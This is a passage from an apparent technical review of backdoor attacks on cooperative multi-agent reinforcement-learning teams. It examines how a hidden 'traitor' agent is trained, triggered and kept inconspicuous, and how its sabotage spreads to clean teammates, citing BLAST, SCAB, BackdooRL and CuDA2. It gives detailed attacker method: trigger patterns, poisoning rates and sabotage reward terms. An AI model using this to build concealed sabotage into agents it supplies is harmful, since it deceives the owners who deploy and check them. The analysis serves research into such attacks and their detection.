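Wei and colleagues say they require the backdoored policy to earn near-optimal return, rather than match the original policy, because this gives the attacker more room to build a damaging backdoor. They contrast this with attacks based on a "safe subspace", the idea behind Co-Trojan, in which the backdoored policy must match the original in every state that undisturbed play could reach.

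Published attacks on teams mostly report average returns or winning rates, which are the weakest kind of evidence that a backdoored agent's behavior is "identical" to a normal agent's. Liu and colleagues go a little further. In Surround, their victim produced the four-step backdoor response only 0.7% of the time against a normal opponent, and they describe its overall mix of moves as close to a normal player's. That mix records how often the agent makes each move but not in which situations, so it is much weaker evidence than showing that the two agents behave the same way after every history.

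There is some evidence that real backdoors fail the stricter tests. *BehaviorGuard* reports that even when no trigger is present, backdoored policies assign noticeably different probabilities to actions than clean policies do. In the Atari game Breakout, the probabilities of backdoored policies strayed further from their usual values than those of clean policies did. In a two-player sumo game, the backdoored policies were abnormally regular. The paper attributes the difference to a conflict between the policy's normal task and its hidden one, and claims that the difference is inevitable, but the experiments don't establish this. If triggers never occur in normal play, there can be a backdoored policy that matches the clean one exactly whenever the trigger is absent, though it is not known whether training one network on both tasks will find it.

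The user's resources decide which test applies. Without a clean copy to compare actions with, a user can measure returns and little else.

### BLAST's four measures

Fang and colleagues compute four percentages. Each is the difference in average episode reward or winning rate between a team that includes the traitor and the clean team, divided by the clean team's figure. The clean team always plays without the trigger. The table shows the results for the StarCraft map 8m, where the eight agents had learned with VDN. The clean team earned an average reward of 19.55 and won 95.6% of its games.

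| Measure | Team with the traitor | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean performance variance rate | Reward without the trigger: 19.23 | (19.55 − 19.23) / 19.55 | 1.6% |
| Winning rate variance rate | Wins without the trigger: 93.7% | (95.6 − 93.7) / 95.6 | 2.0% |
| Attack effectiveness rate | Reward with the trigger: 10.05 | (19.55 − 10.05) / 19.55 | 48.6% |
| Attack success rate | Wins with the trigger: 3.1% | (95.6 − 3.1) / 95.6 | 96.7% |

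(The rounded figures in the last row give 96.8%, but the paper prints 96.7%.) This reference calls the clean performance variance rate the "clean-performance loss". Despite the word "variance", the rate doesn't measure how much results vary from game to game.

The attack success rate is the relative fall in the team's winning rate, not the share of triggers that work. Liu and colleagues report that share for SCAB as the trigger success rate, so BLAST's 96.7% and SCAB's 91.3% measure different things. A traitor could respond to every trigger and still have a low attack success rate if its teammates won without it.

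An attack can reduce a team's winning rate much more than its reward. On the map 8m, the trigger eliminates nearly all the team's wins but only about half its reward, because the game gives reward for damage and kills even in battles the team loses. Measuring only reward can also make the traitor's disguise look better than it is. On the map 2s3z with MAPPO, the dormant traitor lowers the team's reward by 2.8% but its winning rate by 7.3%, from 97.9% to 90.8%.

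These losses are easier to judge by how many games an owner would have to play to notice them. If the owner plays the same number of games with each team and counts a gap as real when it exceeds two standard errors, noticing the drop from 95.6% to 93.7% on 8m would take about 1,100 games per team. Noticing the drop on 2s3z with MAPPO would take about 80. The owner also needs a clean team that can play against the same enemies for comparison.

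The paper's winning rate variance rate of 4.6% for 2s3z with VDN appears to be wrong. The same row shows the winning rate falling from 95.1% to 93.6%, a relative loss of about 1.6%. Only one digit differs, so this may be a misprint. The other 35 percentages in the table agree with their rows to within a tenth of a percentage point.

The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. The second condition compares a team that has a traitor with a clean team that sees the same trigger, but Fang and colleagues use a clean team that never sees it. An enemy soldier who paces up and down for five steps isn't shooting during that time, so the trigger probably does the clean team little harm and may even help it. The drop on 8m is far too large for the baseline to matter much. With a smaller effect, or a trigger that interferes with the agent's own sensors, testing a clean team that sees the trigger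 could change the conclusion.

Because of the baseline, the attack success rate also counts damage unrelated to the trigger. An always-on traitor that held its team to a 3.1% win rate with or without the trigger would have the same 96.7% attack success rate. Only the variance rates would show that it wasn't hidden, so a high attack success rate means little without them.

Percentage losses of reward also depend on where the reward scale starts. Adding 100 points to every episode would leave the agents' behaviour unchanged but make every percentage loss smaller. Unlike winning rates, rewards in most tasks have no natural zero, and returns in Simple Spread are negative. A 2% loss of reward therefore may not be equally easy to notice in StarCraft and Simple Spread.

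Even BLAST and the 2024 attack it extends calculate the "clean performance variance rate" differently. Yu and colleagues based the 2024 figure on winning rate, while BLAST's headline figure is based on reward. For 8m with VDN, these figures are 3.7% and 1.6%. BLAST's figure based on winning rate is 2.0%, so the disguise did improve, but by less than the gap between the headline figures. Both papers define attack success by winning rate, and the attack success rate rose from 91.6% to 96.7%.

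### Why a low poisoning rate matters

Fang and colleagues list among the attacker's goals a low poisoning rate and triggers that are hard to notice and occur as rarely as possible. The poisoning rate is the share of training episodes in which the attacker inserts the trigger and changes the reward. How often triggers appear after deployment is a separate choice. If the trigger appeared in one game out of a hundred, the team on 8m would win about 92.8% of its games, whatever the poisoning rate had been.

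In many poisoning attacks, the attacker adds doctored examples to someone else's dataset and has to keep them rare because somebody might look at the data. But the participant in BLAST's first scenario retrains her agent on her own machines, and nobody else sees her training episodes, so it isn't obvious why she should care whether she poisons 5% or 50% of them.

Her reason is that one network has to learn two tasks. Training that rewards sabotage changes weights the agent also uses in normal play, so too much of it can make the agent a worse teammate while the backdoor is dormant. BLAST's training curves show rewards and winning rates in games without the trigger falling when the retraining begins, then climbing back to nearly their old level as it continues. This reason applies however the attacker gets the policy into the team, because even an attacker with complete privacy has to deliver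 a policy that performs well.

A second reason for a low rate is to avoid detection during training, which matters only where the user can watch. A user who trains an agent in a malicious simulator or with a malicious practice partner sees every episode. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* accordingly treats a lower rate as stealthier, and requires the simulator's interference to be both infrequent and subtle. A contractor's poisoned episodes are exposed if the contract gives the user training logs or access to the data, but not if it provides only the finished policy. Someone who publishes a policy for download or swaps a stored file has nothing to hide at this stage, because training is over before the user finds the policy.

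An attacker with full control doesn't strictly need a poisoning rate. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues estimates the policy's ordinary return in each round of training. It improves the attack if the return is high enough and goes back to improving normal performance if the return has fallen too low. This directly controls the return, which is what the attacker cares about. A fixed poisoning rate is a cruder way to control it, and the attacker has to find a good value by trial and error.

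It is uncertain how much a user monitoring training could notice. Liu and colleagues compared clean training with training against their malicious partner, which triggered at a setting of 1%, and report no noticeable differences in the usual summary figures. The victim's average returns support this, at 19.5 in Pong (19.3 in clean training) and 9.2 in Surround (9.3 in clean training). But episodes in Surround lasted 1,837 steps on average with the malicious partner and 1,241 without it, and the 95% confidence intervals (plus or minus 95 and 77 steps) are far from overlapping. Policy loss, an error measure that developers often plot, also differed by a factor of two in that game.

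At the 3% setting, the returns also no longer match. A Pong victim that used a CNN and PPO averaged 15.8 during training, compared with 19.4 with an honest partner, though a user would need an honest run for comparison to notice the gap.

### What the rates count

A rate of 3% or 5% means different things in different papers, because the attackers don't make their random choices equally often. The table includes Daze, the simulator attack from *Beware Untrusted Simulators*. If the agent sees the trigger and doesn't take the target action, Daze replaces the agent's actions with random ones.

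| Attack | When the attacker draws at random | What follows if the draw succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| BLAST | Once per training episode | The trigger appears, and rewards change for the next 20 or 40 steps |
| IMPOSTER | Once per episode, including recorded episodes of the clean team | The trigger appears at a random step, and rewards change for the rest of the episode |
| SCAB | At every step in which the partner is playing to win | The partner performs the trigger for four steps, and loses on purpose if the victim gives the right response |
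| Daze | At every step in a normal state | The agent sees the trigger, and may lose control of its actions for several steps |

Suppose episodes last 100 steps. At a poisoning rate of 5% per episode, 95 out of 100 episodes contain no trigger, so a user who looked through a few recordings would probably miss the poisoning. At 5% per step, more than 99 out of 100 episodes contain at least one trigger, and the same user could hardly avoid seeing one.

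Even rates per episode don't measure the share of data altered. In the 8m game that Yu and colleagues illustrate, the attack period runs from step 11 to step 30, and a clean game ends at about step 31. The attacker changes the reward for roughly two-thirds of a poisoned episode, so a 5% rate alters about 3% of all steps. With SCAB, the share is higher than the set rate. Each successful draw starts a four-step trigger, so at a setting of 5%, triggers could take up around 15% of the game before the partner has given away a point.

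BLAST also uses its rate twice, first to choose whether a new episode will contain the trigger, and later to choose whether a network update will draw on stored poisoned episodes or stored clean ones. The second use determines how much the agent practises sabotage. An attacker who controls training could separate the two, for example by collecting thousands of poisoned episodes and using them in only a few updates.

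### What happens as the rate rises

Fang and colleagues retrained their traitor at rates of 2, 5, 10 and 20%. Attack success and clean-performance loss both rose with the rate, and they chose 5% as the best balance for most of their experiments. On 2s3z they used 2% and doubled the attack period, which is how long the traitor misbehaves after each trigger. The attack success rate with VDN still reached 95.5%, so the best rate depends on the map and the attack period.

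Chang's results in Simple Spread don't follow that pattern. The clean QMIX team had an average return of −117.90 (lower is worse). When an imitation with no backdoor replaced one of its agents, the average fell to −124.53.

| Poisoning rate | Return without the trigger | Return with the trigger | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −127.11 | −129.85 | 2.74 |
| 2% | −127.70 | −131.16 | 3.46 |
| 3% | −127.49 | −141.07 | 13.58 |
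| 5% | −127.75 | −134.64 | 6.89 |

The damage is greatest at 3% and falls by half at 5%. Each figure is an average over 1,000 episodes, so chance variation in the evaluation is unlikely to explain the difference. Variation in training might explain it, because two runs with the same settings can produce quite different agents. Without repeated training runs at each rate, the results show only that 3% worked best in this experiment, not that it is the optimum.

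Poisoning 5% of episodes instead of 1% hardly changes the return without the trigger, so it barely weakens the disguise. The 3% traitor scores 9.6 points below the clean policy, and imperfect copying accounts for 6.6 of those points. That loss is much easier to notice than BLAST's. If Chang's plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations between episodes, about 20 episodes with each policy would show the difference.

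It is also unclear how much of the damage the backdoor causes. The trigger is five steps in which every number in the agent's observation is zero, and Chang gives no result for the clean policy under the same conditions. A clean disc that couldn't see anything for five steps would presumably do worse too. That alone might account for the falls of about three points at 1% and 2%, though it can't easily explain the much larger fall at 3%.

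Liu and colleagues do include this control. The table shows their results for Pong with a CNN and PPO. The last two columns give the trained victim's average return, first against an opponent that never uses the trigger and then when trigger moves make up 30% of play.

| Trigger injection probability | Triggers that work | Return, no triggers | Return, 30% triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no attack) | – | 18.9 | 19.4 |
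| 1% | 33.4% | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| 2% | 34.7% | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| 3% | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| 4% | 51.3% | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| 5% | 55.4% | 12.2 | 10.5 |

The top row shows that the trigger alone does not harm a clean victim, so the drops in the other rows come from what the victim learned. At 5%, the victim has lost more than a third of its normal return, and only slightly more than half of the triggers work. An attacker who only raised the rate to make the backdoor reliable would get an agent that plays badly even without the trigger.

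Trigger success rate is a poor guide to damage. At 1%, only a third of triggers succeed, yet the victim's return falls by 6.9 points, from 18.8 to 11.9. At 5%, it falls by 1.7 points, from 12.2 to 10.5. The 1% victim's normal return is also almost the same as a clean agent's. For an attacker who wants a good agent that fails on command, the lowest rate tested therefore works best in this experiment, even though it has the lowest trigger success rate.

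Under BLAST's measure, the two settings would rank in the opposite order. At the 5% setting, the return with triggers is 44% below the clean victim's 18.9, and at the 1% setting it is 37% below. Most of the 44% drop occurs even when nobody triggers the backdoor.

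## How is the traitor triggered, and how does one agent make the team fail?

Someone or something must produce the trigger, and the traitor must then do more damage than its competent teammates can make up for. Published triggers range from a few altered pixels to an enemy soldier taking a few steps, and who could produce them outside a simulator varies a lot.

### Four kinds of trigger

The oldest kind of trigger is a visible patch, a small block of altered pixels in the agent's image of the world, as used in the Atari attack TrojDRL. If the patch exists only in the image data, the attacker needs a way to change that data. According to *BackdooRL*, this limits such attacks to simple settings like Atari games. With a self-driving car, for example, an attacker can drive another car into the camera's view but can't remove a landmark from the image.

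A single unusual state of the environment can also serve as a trigger. Fang and colleagues describe One4All, in which the backdoor switches on when the distance between agents meets a set condition. They also describe an attack on traffic-control software in which a particular combination of vehicle positions and speeds makes the software order vehicles to slow down in a way that causes a crash or a jam. Triggers like these can be "in-distribution", meaning that the environment could produce them without an attacker, whereas a patch is usually "out-of-distribution" and so easier to recognize as foreign.

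The trigger in *BackdooRL* is a sequence of moves by an opponent, which in the main experiments stands still for a while. The victim has to keep failing after the opponent starts moving again, so it must remember the trigger, but a recurrent network's memory of it fades within a few hundred steps. *BackdooRL* therefore trained the failing behavior to lose quickly, by reversing the normal reward and adding a penalty for every step. Agents trained this way lost in 12 to 51% fewer steps than agents that did nothing.

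The researchers tested the finished victims in four simulated contests. In Run to Goal, two robots race for opposite finish lines. This counts as two contests because they ran it once with four-legged robots and once with humanoids. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to block another, and in Sumo each tries to knock the other down. The arrows in the table go from results without the trigger to results with it.

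| Game | Victim wins | Ties | Victim loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 49.9% → 23.8% | 5.1% → 2.4% | 45.0% → 73.8% |
| Run to Goal, humanoid | 47.1% → 9.9% | 0.7% → 69.3% | 52.2% → 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% → 17.0% | 0% → 0% | 50.1% → 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% → 10.9% | 42.2% → 54.7% | 29.7% → 34.4% |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of 17 to 37% in the victim's winning rate, is in percentage points. In relative terms, the victim lost between half and four-fifths of its wins. The paper also claims that the victim's losing rate rises by 4 to 33%, but this is wrong for humanoid Run to Goal, where the triggered victim lost far less often than before. Most of those games ended in a tie, which might be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a robot from finishing its job.

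Longer triggers generally did more damage. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 27.8% of games after a five-step freeze, 19.9% after a ten-step freeze, and none after a freeze of 30 steps or more. Most of the victim's games lasted 60 to 70 steps, though, so a 30-step freeze takes up nearly half the game. The paper says that the human eye couldn't make out the trigger in any experiment, but it describes no test with viewers. Other poses, such as a bent left arm, also worked as triggers.

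### BLAST's pattern in space and time

Yu and colleagues made the trigger depend on where an outside object is and what it does. They define the trigger as a pair (Ψ, ζ). Ψ is a logical formula about the object's position relative to the traitor at several consecutive steps, and it can join conditions with "and", "or" and "if … then … else". ζ is the list of moves the object makes.

In the 2024 StarCraft version, the pacing enemy soldier starts 8.8 to 9.0 units east of the traitor. It moves west and back twice, ending each westward move 6.1 to 6.3 units from the traitor. Throughout, it must stay within 0.1 units of the traitor's north–south position. The backdoor switches on only when all five positions have matched.

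BLAST uses the same moves on the maps 8m and 2s3z, with distances of 0.98 to 1.00 and 0.68 to 0.70. These are the 2024 figures divided by nine, which is apparently how far a unit can see. If so, the soldier paces between the edge of the traitor's vision and a point about a third of the way in. BLAST uses a four-step version on 3m. In the grid-based Pursuit, an evader walks once around a small square near the traitor (west, south, east, north).

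In BLAST, the traitor misbehaves for a set period after the trigger pattern is complete. Most earlier backdoors act the moment the trigger appears, so the trigger and the bad action appear together in the records. Fang and colleagues regard the delay as the main reason the detectors they tried mostly failed.

### Who could produce a trigger, and could it happen by accident?

Only someone with access to the agent's data can add a digital patch, and that person could often do worse things. A printed patch is much easier to add, since anyone who can get near the robot can put one up. Neither patch is likely to appear by accident unless the attacker picked a common shape.

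If the trigger is a state of the world, the attacker needs someone who can bring that state about. In the traffic attack, one driver could do this by speeding up or slowing down at the right moment, but ordinary traffic could also activate the backdoor before the attacker intends. This risk is greater when the trigger is a distance between agents, because cooperating agents approach and leave each other all the time, so the backdoor might activate on its first day of use.

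Standing still has the same problem. It may be rare in a boxing match between programs, but a real robot also stands still when its battery is flat or a joint jams. The attacker also needs an agent of her own in the victim's view. A purely cooperative team has no opponent, so this agent has to be a teammate or a passer-by.

BLAST's trigger needs an object that the attacker can move around near the team. Yu and colleagues suggest connected self-driving cars as a target, where the object could be another car on the same road. Its driver would have to know which of several identical-looking cars was running the backdoored policy.

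Accidental triggers should be much rarer with a pattern this specific, though neither paper measured how often they occur. Suppose the traitor stands still, and an enemy is equally likely to be anywhere within nine units of it and chooses at random among five actions. The enemy has about a 1 in 6,400 chance of being in the right starting place, and then a 1 in 625 chance of making the four right moves. With eight enemies and 30 steps per game, that gives roughly one accidental trigger in 17,000 games. This estimate is crude, because real enemies advance on their targets instead of moving at random, and a moving traitor would usually break the pattern.

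The narrow ranges that prevent accidental triggering also make the trigger hard to produce on purpose. The attacker has to hit each position to within about 1% of the traitor's range of vision, five times in a row. In the experiments, the program reads exact positions from the simulator, waits until an enemy is in the right starting place, and takes control of it. Neither paper reports how often a game had no suitable enemy, or tests what happens when the traitor's sensors are noisy. On a road, an attacker would probably have to accept much wider ranges and more accidental triggering.

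### How the harm reaches clean teammates

While BLAST trains the traitor, the teammates' networks stay fixed. The traitor can't change their rules, so it can affect them only by changing what they observe. Fang and colleagues write teammate i's next observation as

ôᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = F(oᵢ,ₜ, âₖ,ₜ, a₋ₖ,ₜ)

where oᵢ,ₜ is what teammate i observes now, âₖ,ₜ is the traitor's malicious action, and a₋ₖ,ₜ are the actions of everyone else. F stands for the way the environment turns these into the next observation. The teammate's clean policy then responds to ôᵢ,ₜ₊₁ in the way it has learned.

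The teammates influence the traitor too, and their good play can limit the damage. In *Attacking cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning by adversarial minority influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues had proposed a filter that keeps only the influence of the attacker's agent on the others. Fang and colleagues build this one-way influence into the traitor's two-term reward. The traitor receives this reward only during the attack period and otherwise earns the ordinary team reward, which keeps it playing well.

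The *failure term* pulls teammates towards a situation that went badly before. The attacker first lets the clean team play, sometimes with random actions for variety, and records what every agent observes. She finds the step with the lowest team reward and saves the observation that followed it for each teammate, oᵢᶠᵃⁱˡ. The traitor then earns more the closer its teammates come to those observations:

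r_FS = − Σ ‖ôᵢ,ₜ₊₁ − oᵢᶠᵃⁱˡ‖

The sum runs over all the teammates, and the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers.

The lowest reward probably doesn't always mark a failure. In StarCraft, the team earns rewards for damage, kills and victory, and gets 0 when all its units die. A step in which nobody hits anything would presumably also earn 0. Many steps could then tie for the lowest reward, including some before the battle starts, and the paper doesn't specify how ties are broken.

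The *deviation term* rewards the traitor for changing what its teammates do next:

r_AD = Σ d(âᵢ,ₜ₊₁, aᵢ,ₜ₊₁)

Here aᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is the action teammate i would take next if the traitor behaved normally, âᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is the action it takes after the malicious move, and d is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. On 8m, which has seven clean teammates, the sum runs from 0 to 7. To compute it, the training program has to try both versions of the same moment:

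1. It saves the state of the game, including what each network currently remembers.
2. It has the traitor's clean policy choose an action, plays one step, and notes what every teammate would do next.
3. It restores the saved state.
4. It plays the step again with the traitor's malicious action and the teammates' original actions, and again notes what each would do next.
5. It counts the teammates whose next action has changed.

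The program rescales both terms to the range of the ordinary team reward, so that sabotage training doesn't swamp what the agent knows about normal play. The traitor's reward is then

r = (1 − λ) × r_FS + λ × r_AD

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the deviation term. Most of the experiments use λ = 0.5.

### Which part of the reward does the work

The 2024 attack combined the same deviation term with a simpler second term. This second term reversed the team reward rather than aiming at recorded failures, so the best possible step gave the traitor the lowest reward and the worst step gave it the highest. Both papers varied λ on the map 8m. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the relative fall in the team's winning rate.

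| λ | 2024 attack, VDN | 2024 attack, QMIX | BLAST, VDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no deviation term) | 79.1% | 69.0% | 84.4% |
| 0.2 | 90.6% | 82.4% | – |
| 0.5 | 91.6% | 90.7% | 96.7% |
| 0.8 | 68.6% | 70.0% | – |
| 1 (deviation term only) | 13.2% | 11.2% | 16.4% |

In BLAST, the triggered team still wins about 80% of its games when the traitor trains on the deviation term alone, about 15% with the failure term alone, and 3% with both in equal parts.

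The deviation term has so little effect alone because it counts every change in teammates' actions, good or bad. A marine who switches to an equally good target adds as much to the traitor's reward as one who walks out of the battle. The term also measures changes only one step ahead. The failure term steers the traitor toward making the team fail, and the deviation term seems to help it find actions that teammates respond to.

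Replacing the reversed reward with the failure term raised the success rate by only about five points, with or without the deviation term, so an attacker who just reversed the reward would already get most of the damage. Neither paper reports repeated training runs, so a gap of that size could partly be luck. In the 2024 QMIX runs, the dormant traitor's loss went from 3.9% to 5.9%, back to 3.9% and up to 6.1% as λ rose from 0 to 0.8, which looks more like chance than a trend. The gap between using one term and using two is much larger and appears for both algorithms, so it is probably real.

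### Results across maps and algorithms

Clean teams won 95 to 98% of their games on every map. The table shows how often the same teams won after the traitor saw its trigger, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Map | VDN | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m (three agents) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 13.2% (86.5%) |
| 2s3z (five agents) | 4.3% (95.5%) | 1.9% (98.0%) | 16.7% (83.0%) |
| 8m (eight agents) | 3.1% (96.7%) | 4.6% (95.1%) | 18.4% (81.1%) |

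Reward fell furthest on 3m, the smallest map, where the team lost 86 to 89% of its reward with VDN and QMIX, compared with about half on the other two maps. This isn't surprising, since one marine is a third of the team on 3m.

Fang and colleagues found MAPPO teams a bit more robust but don't say why. MAPPO agents may be harder to mislead, or the traitor may have learned its job less well. BLAST's published training procedure relies on stored episodes, which suits VDN and QMIX, but MAPPO normally learns only from fresh games. The traitor also hid less well in MAPPO teams. While dormant, it reduced their wins by 3.5 to 7.3%, compared with 3.4% or less for QMIX teams. Doing worse at both sabotage and hiding suggests a training problem, but the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

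Screenshots from games on 8m and 2s3z show how the traitor made its team lose. A clean team concentrates its fire and kills the enemies one after another. After the trigger, the traitor left the main fight but kept moving where its teammates could see it. Some of them followed it into bad positions or stopped shooting to move, and the enemy attacked those who stayed behind. The whole team died, with the traitor last. In the 8m game from the 2024 paper, two of the seven teammates reacted to the traitor directly.

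Staying in view makes sense because a teammate that can't see the traitor has little reason to change its next move. But the screenshots come from single games, and the papers don't report how often the traitor used this tactic.

The Pursuit results are less detailed. Fang and colleagues attacked VDN and QMIX teams and show falling reward curves, but give no table of figures. They also compare two runs from the same random starting point, one with the trigger and one without. All the clean pursuers earned less during the attack period, and most took a while to recover afterwards. Fang and colleagues attribute the slow recovery to the traitor having led some pursuers away from the remaining evaders. Such a delay would be useful to an attacker because the harm continues after the traitor returns to normal behavior.

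### What the attacker needs to train such a traitor

Besides control of one agent, a BLAST attacker needs the clean policy she is replacing, a simulator that can return to a saved state, and the teammates' policies, including their internal memory. Without the teammates' policies, she could not work out how they would respond to each move.

A contractor who trained the whole team has all of this. So does a participant who received a copy of the trained team, as in the scenario Yu and colleagues describe. Someone who publishes a policy for strangers to download does not know which teammates it will have. They could train it against teams of their own and hope the effect carries over. But in BLAST's experiments the traitor always played with the teammates it had trained with, and nobody has shown that it can mislead teammates it did not train with.

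The rollback happens only in training. Once the team is running, the traitor is a single network with the same structure as the clean one and no extra parts.

Chen and colleagues considered the same before-and-after comparison for their 2022 attack but rejected it. They argued that supporting rollback makes a simulator much more complicated, that rolling back the real world is often impossible, and that comparing one step misses effects that appear several steps later. They instead used a pair of small networks that each turn an observation into a list of 64 numbers. One network never changes, while the other learns to copy it on observations from normal games. The two lists nearly match when a teammate sees something familiar and differ more when it sees something new, so the gap measures how unusual the observation is. This method is less demanding than BLAST's, but it shows only that teammates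 saw something unusual, not that they acted differently.

### Other ways to compromise a team

Attack designs differ in how many agents carry the malicious behavior. The descriptions of MARNet and One4All below follow Fang and colleagues.

| Attack | Agents that carry malicious behavior | What sets it off | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARNet | All | A change in what the agents observe | An expert model that picks out bad actions, and control over the whole team's training |
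| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | All: one agent that triggers, and teammates with backdoors | The triggering agent's own actions | An extra network that times the trigger, and a one-bit signal after deployment |
| One4All | One | A distance between agents | A harmful action chosen in advance |
| BLAST | One | An outside object's moves | A simulator with rollback, and the teammates' policies |
| CuDA2 | One to three extra agents | Nothing, as they are always on | The teammates' policies to train against, and their positions |

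MARNet is the most direct attack. Every agent that observes the trigger immediately takes a bad action, so harm doesn't have to spread between agents. But the attacker has to poison the whole team, and an owner who checks any one agent might find the backdoor. One4All needs only one agent, which performs a single chosen action when the distance matches the trigger condition. Fang and colleagues criticize One4All for ignoring how teammates affect one another, though they don't compare it with BLAST on the same map.

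The 2022 attack depends on the backdoors in the teammates, so it is misleading to describe it as putting a backdoor in one agent, as both Yu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues do.

In that design, the adversary agent's trigger move has no effect if its teammates don't see it, but if the agent repeats the move all game, somebody may notice. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a trigger policy, a separate network that decides at each step whether to make the move. Its reward is the average novelty of what the teammates see next, minus a fixed penalty for each trigger move. It learned to use fewer trigger moves as training went on. When the researchers replaced the novelty scores with random numbers, the attack failed and normal play suffered too.

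Chen and colleagues also adapted *BackdooRL* to teams for comparison. The teammates still won nearly all their normal games, but the adapted attack couldn't make them fail reliably. Ten trigger moves generally worked better than five. The researchers attribute this to the teammates' limited view. If games with and without the trigger look almost the same to the teammates, they can't learn to behave differently in each.

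The attack's success also depends on the adversary's role in the team. Chen and colleagues tested this on the map MMM, where the team has seven marines, two heavier soldiers called marauders, and a flying medic called a medivac. The attack worked well when the adversary controlled a marauder or the medivac. When it controlled a marine, the attack did no better than the adapted *BackdooRL*, because the marine hardly changed what the others saw. An attacker who can choose which agent to supply would benefit from choosing one that the rest of the team watches or depends on.

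In an appendix, Chen and colleagues also report how the adversary agent affects teammates that have no backdoor. The table gives the team's average return in games with the trigger.

| Map and adversary | Clean team | Adversary with clean teammates | Adversary with backdoored teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_3z | 18.71 | 6.88 | 0.05 |
| 8m | 18.65 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| MMM, marauder | 19.20 | 7.21 | 0.77 |
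| MMM, medivac | 19.18 | 12.26 | 1.11 |

Chen and colleagues emphasize the gap between the last two columns, which shows that the teammates' backdoors work. They say clean teammates react little to the trigger moves and keep trying to complete the task. But the adversary alone reduces a clean team's return by 36 to 63%. On 8m the reduction is 52%, almost the same as BLAST's 51% against a QMIX team on that map. The QMIX team had a return of 9.67 and won only 4.6% of its games, so the clean team, with a return of 8.90, probably lost nearly all of its games too.

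The 2022 adversary did as much damage to reward as BLAST's traitor, which is a problem for BLAST's claim that its influence-based reward is the key to harming a team through one agent. The 2022 adversary had trained beside backdoored teammates on a reversed team reward, with no term for misleading clean teammates. However, it could misbehave for the rest of the game after its first trigger, while BLAST's traitor had 20 steps. BLAST may therefore do the same harm in less time, but only an experiment with equal attack periods could show that.

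CuDA2 adds always-on traitors to a complete team, so a team of six marines grows to seven, eight or nine against six enemies. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the traitors ran into their teammates at the start of the battle, then moved back and forth at the edge of their teammates' vision. BLAST's traitor behaves similarly, although the two groups trained their traitors with different rewards.

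CuDA2's bonus for unfamiliar states uses the same pair of networks as the 2022 attack, applied to the teammates' positions. It rewards the change in novelty rather than novelty itself, so a traitor can't keep collecting the bonus by holding its teammates in one unusual place. Two or three traitors with this bonus lowered the team's win rate clearly more than traitors trained on the reversed reward alone, but the advantage was smaller with a single traitor. The paper reports all these results as graphs, without exact figures.

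### A missing member or an active saboteur?

When BLAST's traitor walks away from the battle, the team loses a soldier, as it would if a robot broke down. The traitor's behavior also causes some of the remaining soldiers to make mistakes, which only sabotage would do.

An experiment could separate the two with one additional team. Its member k would play normally until the trigger appeared and then do nothing for the whole attack period. If J is the average return, the total harm splits into

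J(clean) − J(traitor) = [J(clean) − J(idle)] + [J(idle) − J(traitor)]

The first bracketed part measures the harm from losing a useful member, and the rest measures the harm from sabotage. Neither BLAST nor its 2024 predecessor includes the idle team.

In StarCraft, simply losing one member might badly weaken a team. When every soldier can shoot at every enemy, an army's strength grows roughly with the square of its size, a rule of thumb called Lanchester's square law. By that rule, two marines have 44% of the strength of three, and seven have 77% of the strength of eight. Good tactics can make up for some of this gap, and the benchmark has a map where five marines fight six, but BLAST's teams had trained at full strength. On 3m, where the triggered team never won with VDN or QMIX, an idle marine might have done almost as much harm as a traitor.

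The ablation provides indirect evidence on the other side. With λ = 1, the traitor earns nothing for fighting during the attack period, and its deviation reward is zero whenever it does what the clean policy would have done. It therefore has a reason to stop playing its normal part, yet the team on 8m still won about 80% of its games. If the traitor did drop out of the battle, then losing one marine out of eight for 20 steps is a minor handicap, and most of BLAST's damage on that map comes from sabotage. But the paper doesn't describe what the traitor did, and it may have kept fighting in a slightly different way, for example by shooting at other targets.

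Fang and colleagues also show that the clean teammates moved more and shot less after the trigger. This is consistent with sabotage but doesn't prove it, because teammates who are losing a battle one agent short would probably also behave differently.

The returns in the 2022 appendix don't settle the question either. They show how one bad agent affects clean teammates, but include no idle agent for comparison. The medivac result is suggestive, since the bad medivac caused the smallest loss of the four. A medivac that stops healing deprives the team of healing it needs, but the other nine units can still shoot.

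*BackdooRL* includes an idle agent, though in two-player contests rather than a team. Idle agents also failed, but more slowly. In humanoid Run to Goal, the agent trained to fail did so in about 54 steps, and the idle one in about 110. In You Shall Not Pass, they took 63 and 72 steps, so active failure gave the attacker very little advantage.

CuDA2 comes closest to the missing control in a team. It compares its trained traitors with traitors that stand still throughout the game and traitors that move at random. All of these traitors are added to the original six or eight marines, so the team loses nobody's contribution. The trained traitors lowered the win rate more than the ones that stood still, so sabotage alone can hurt a StarCraft team. How this compares with losing a member is unknown, because nobody removed one of the original marines. CuDA2's traitors also had the whole battle to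 do damage, whereas a hidden traitor has to wait for its trigger.

The split affects how the team's owner can prepare for a traitor. If most of the harm comes from the missing member, a spare agent would restore most of the team's performance, and the owner could prepare as they would for a breakdown. If most of it comes from sabotage, a spare won't help much while the other agents can still see the traitor.

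## Can a rule-based or closed policy be copied well enough to be replaced?

The attacker in IMPOSTER has a working simulator but only black-box access to the clean policy, which may be handwritten rules or a closed policy on a vendor's server. Unlike BLAST's attacker, she can't retrain the policy, so she has to build a replacement that imitates it and hide a backdoor in the replacement.

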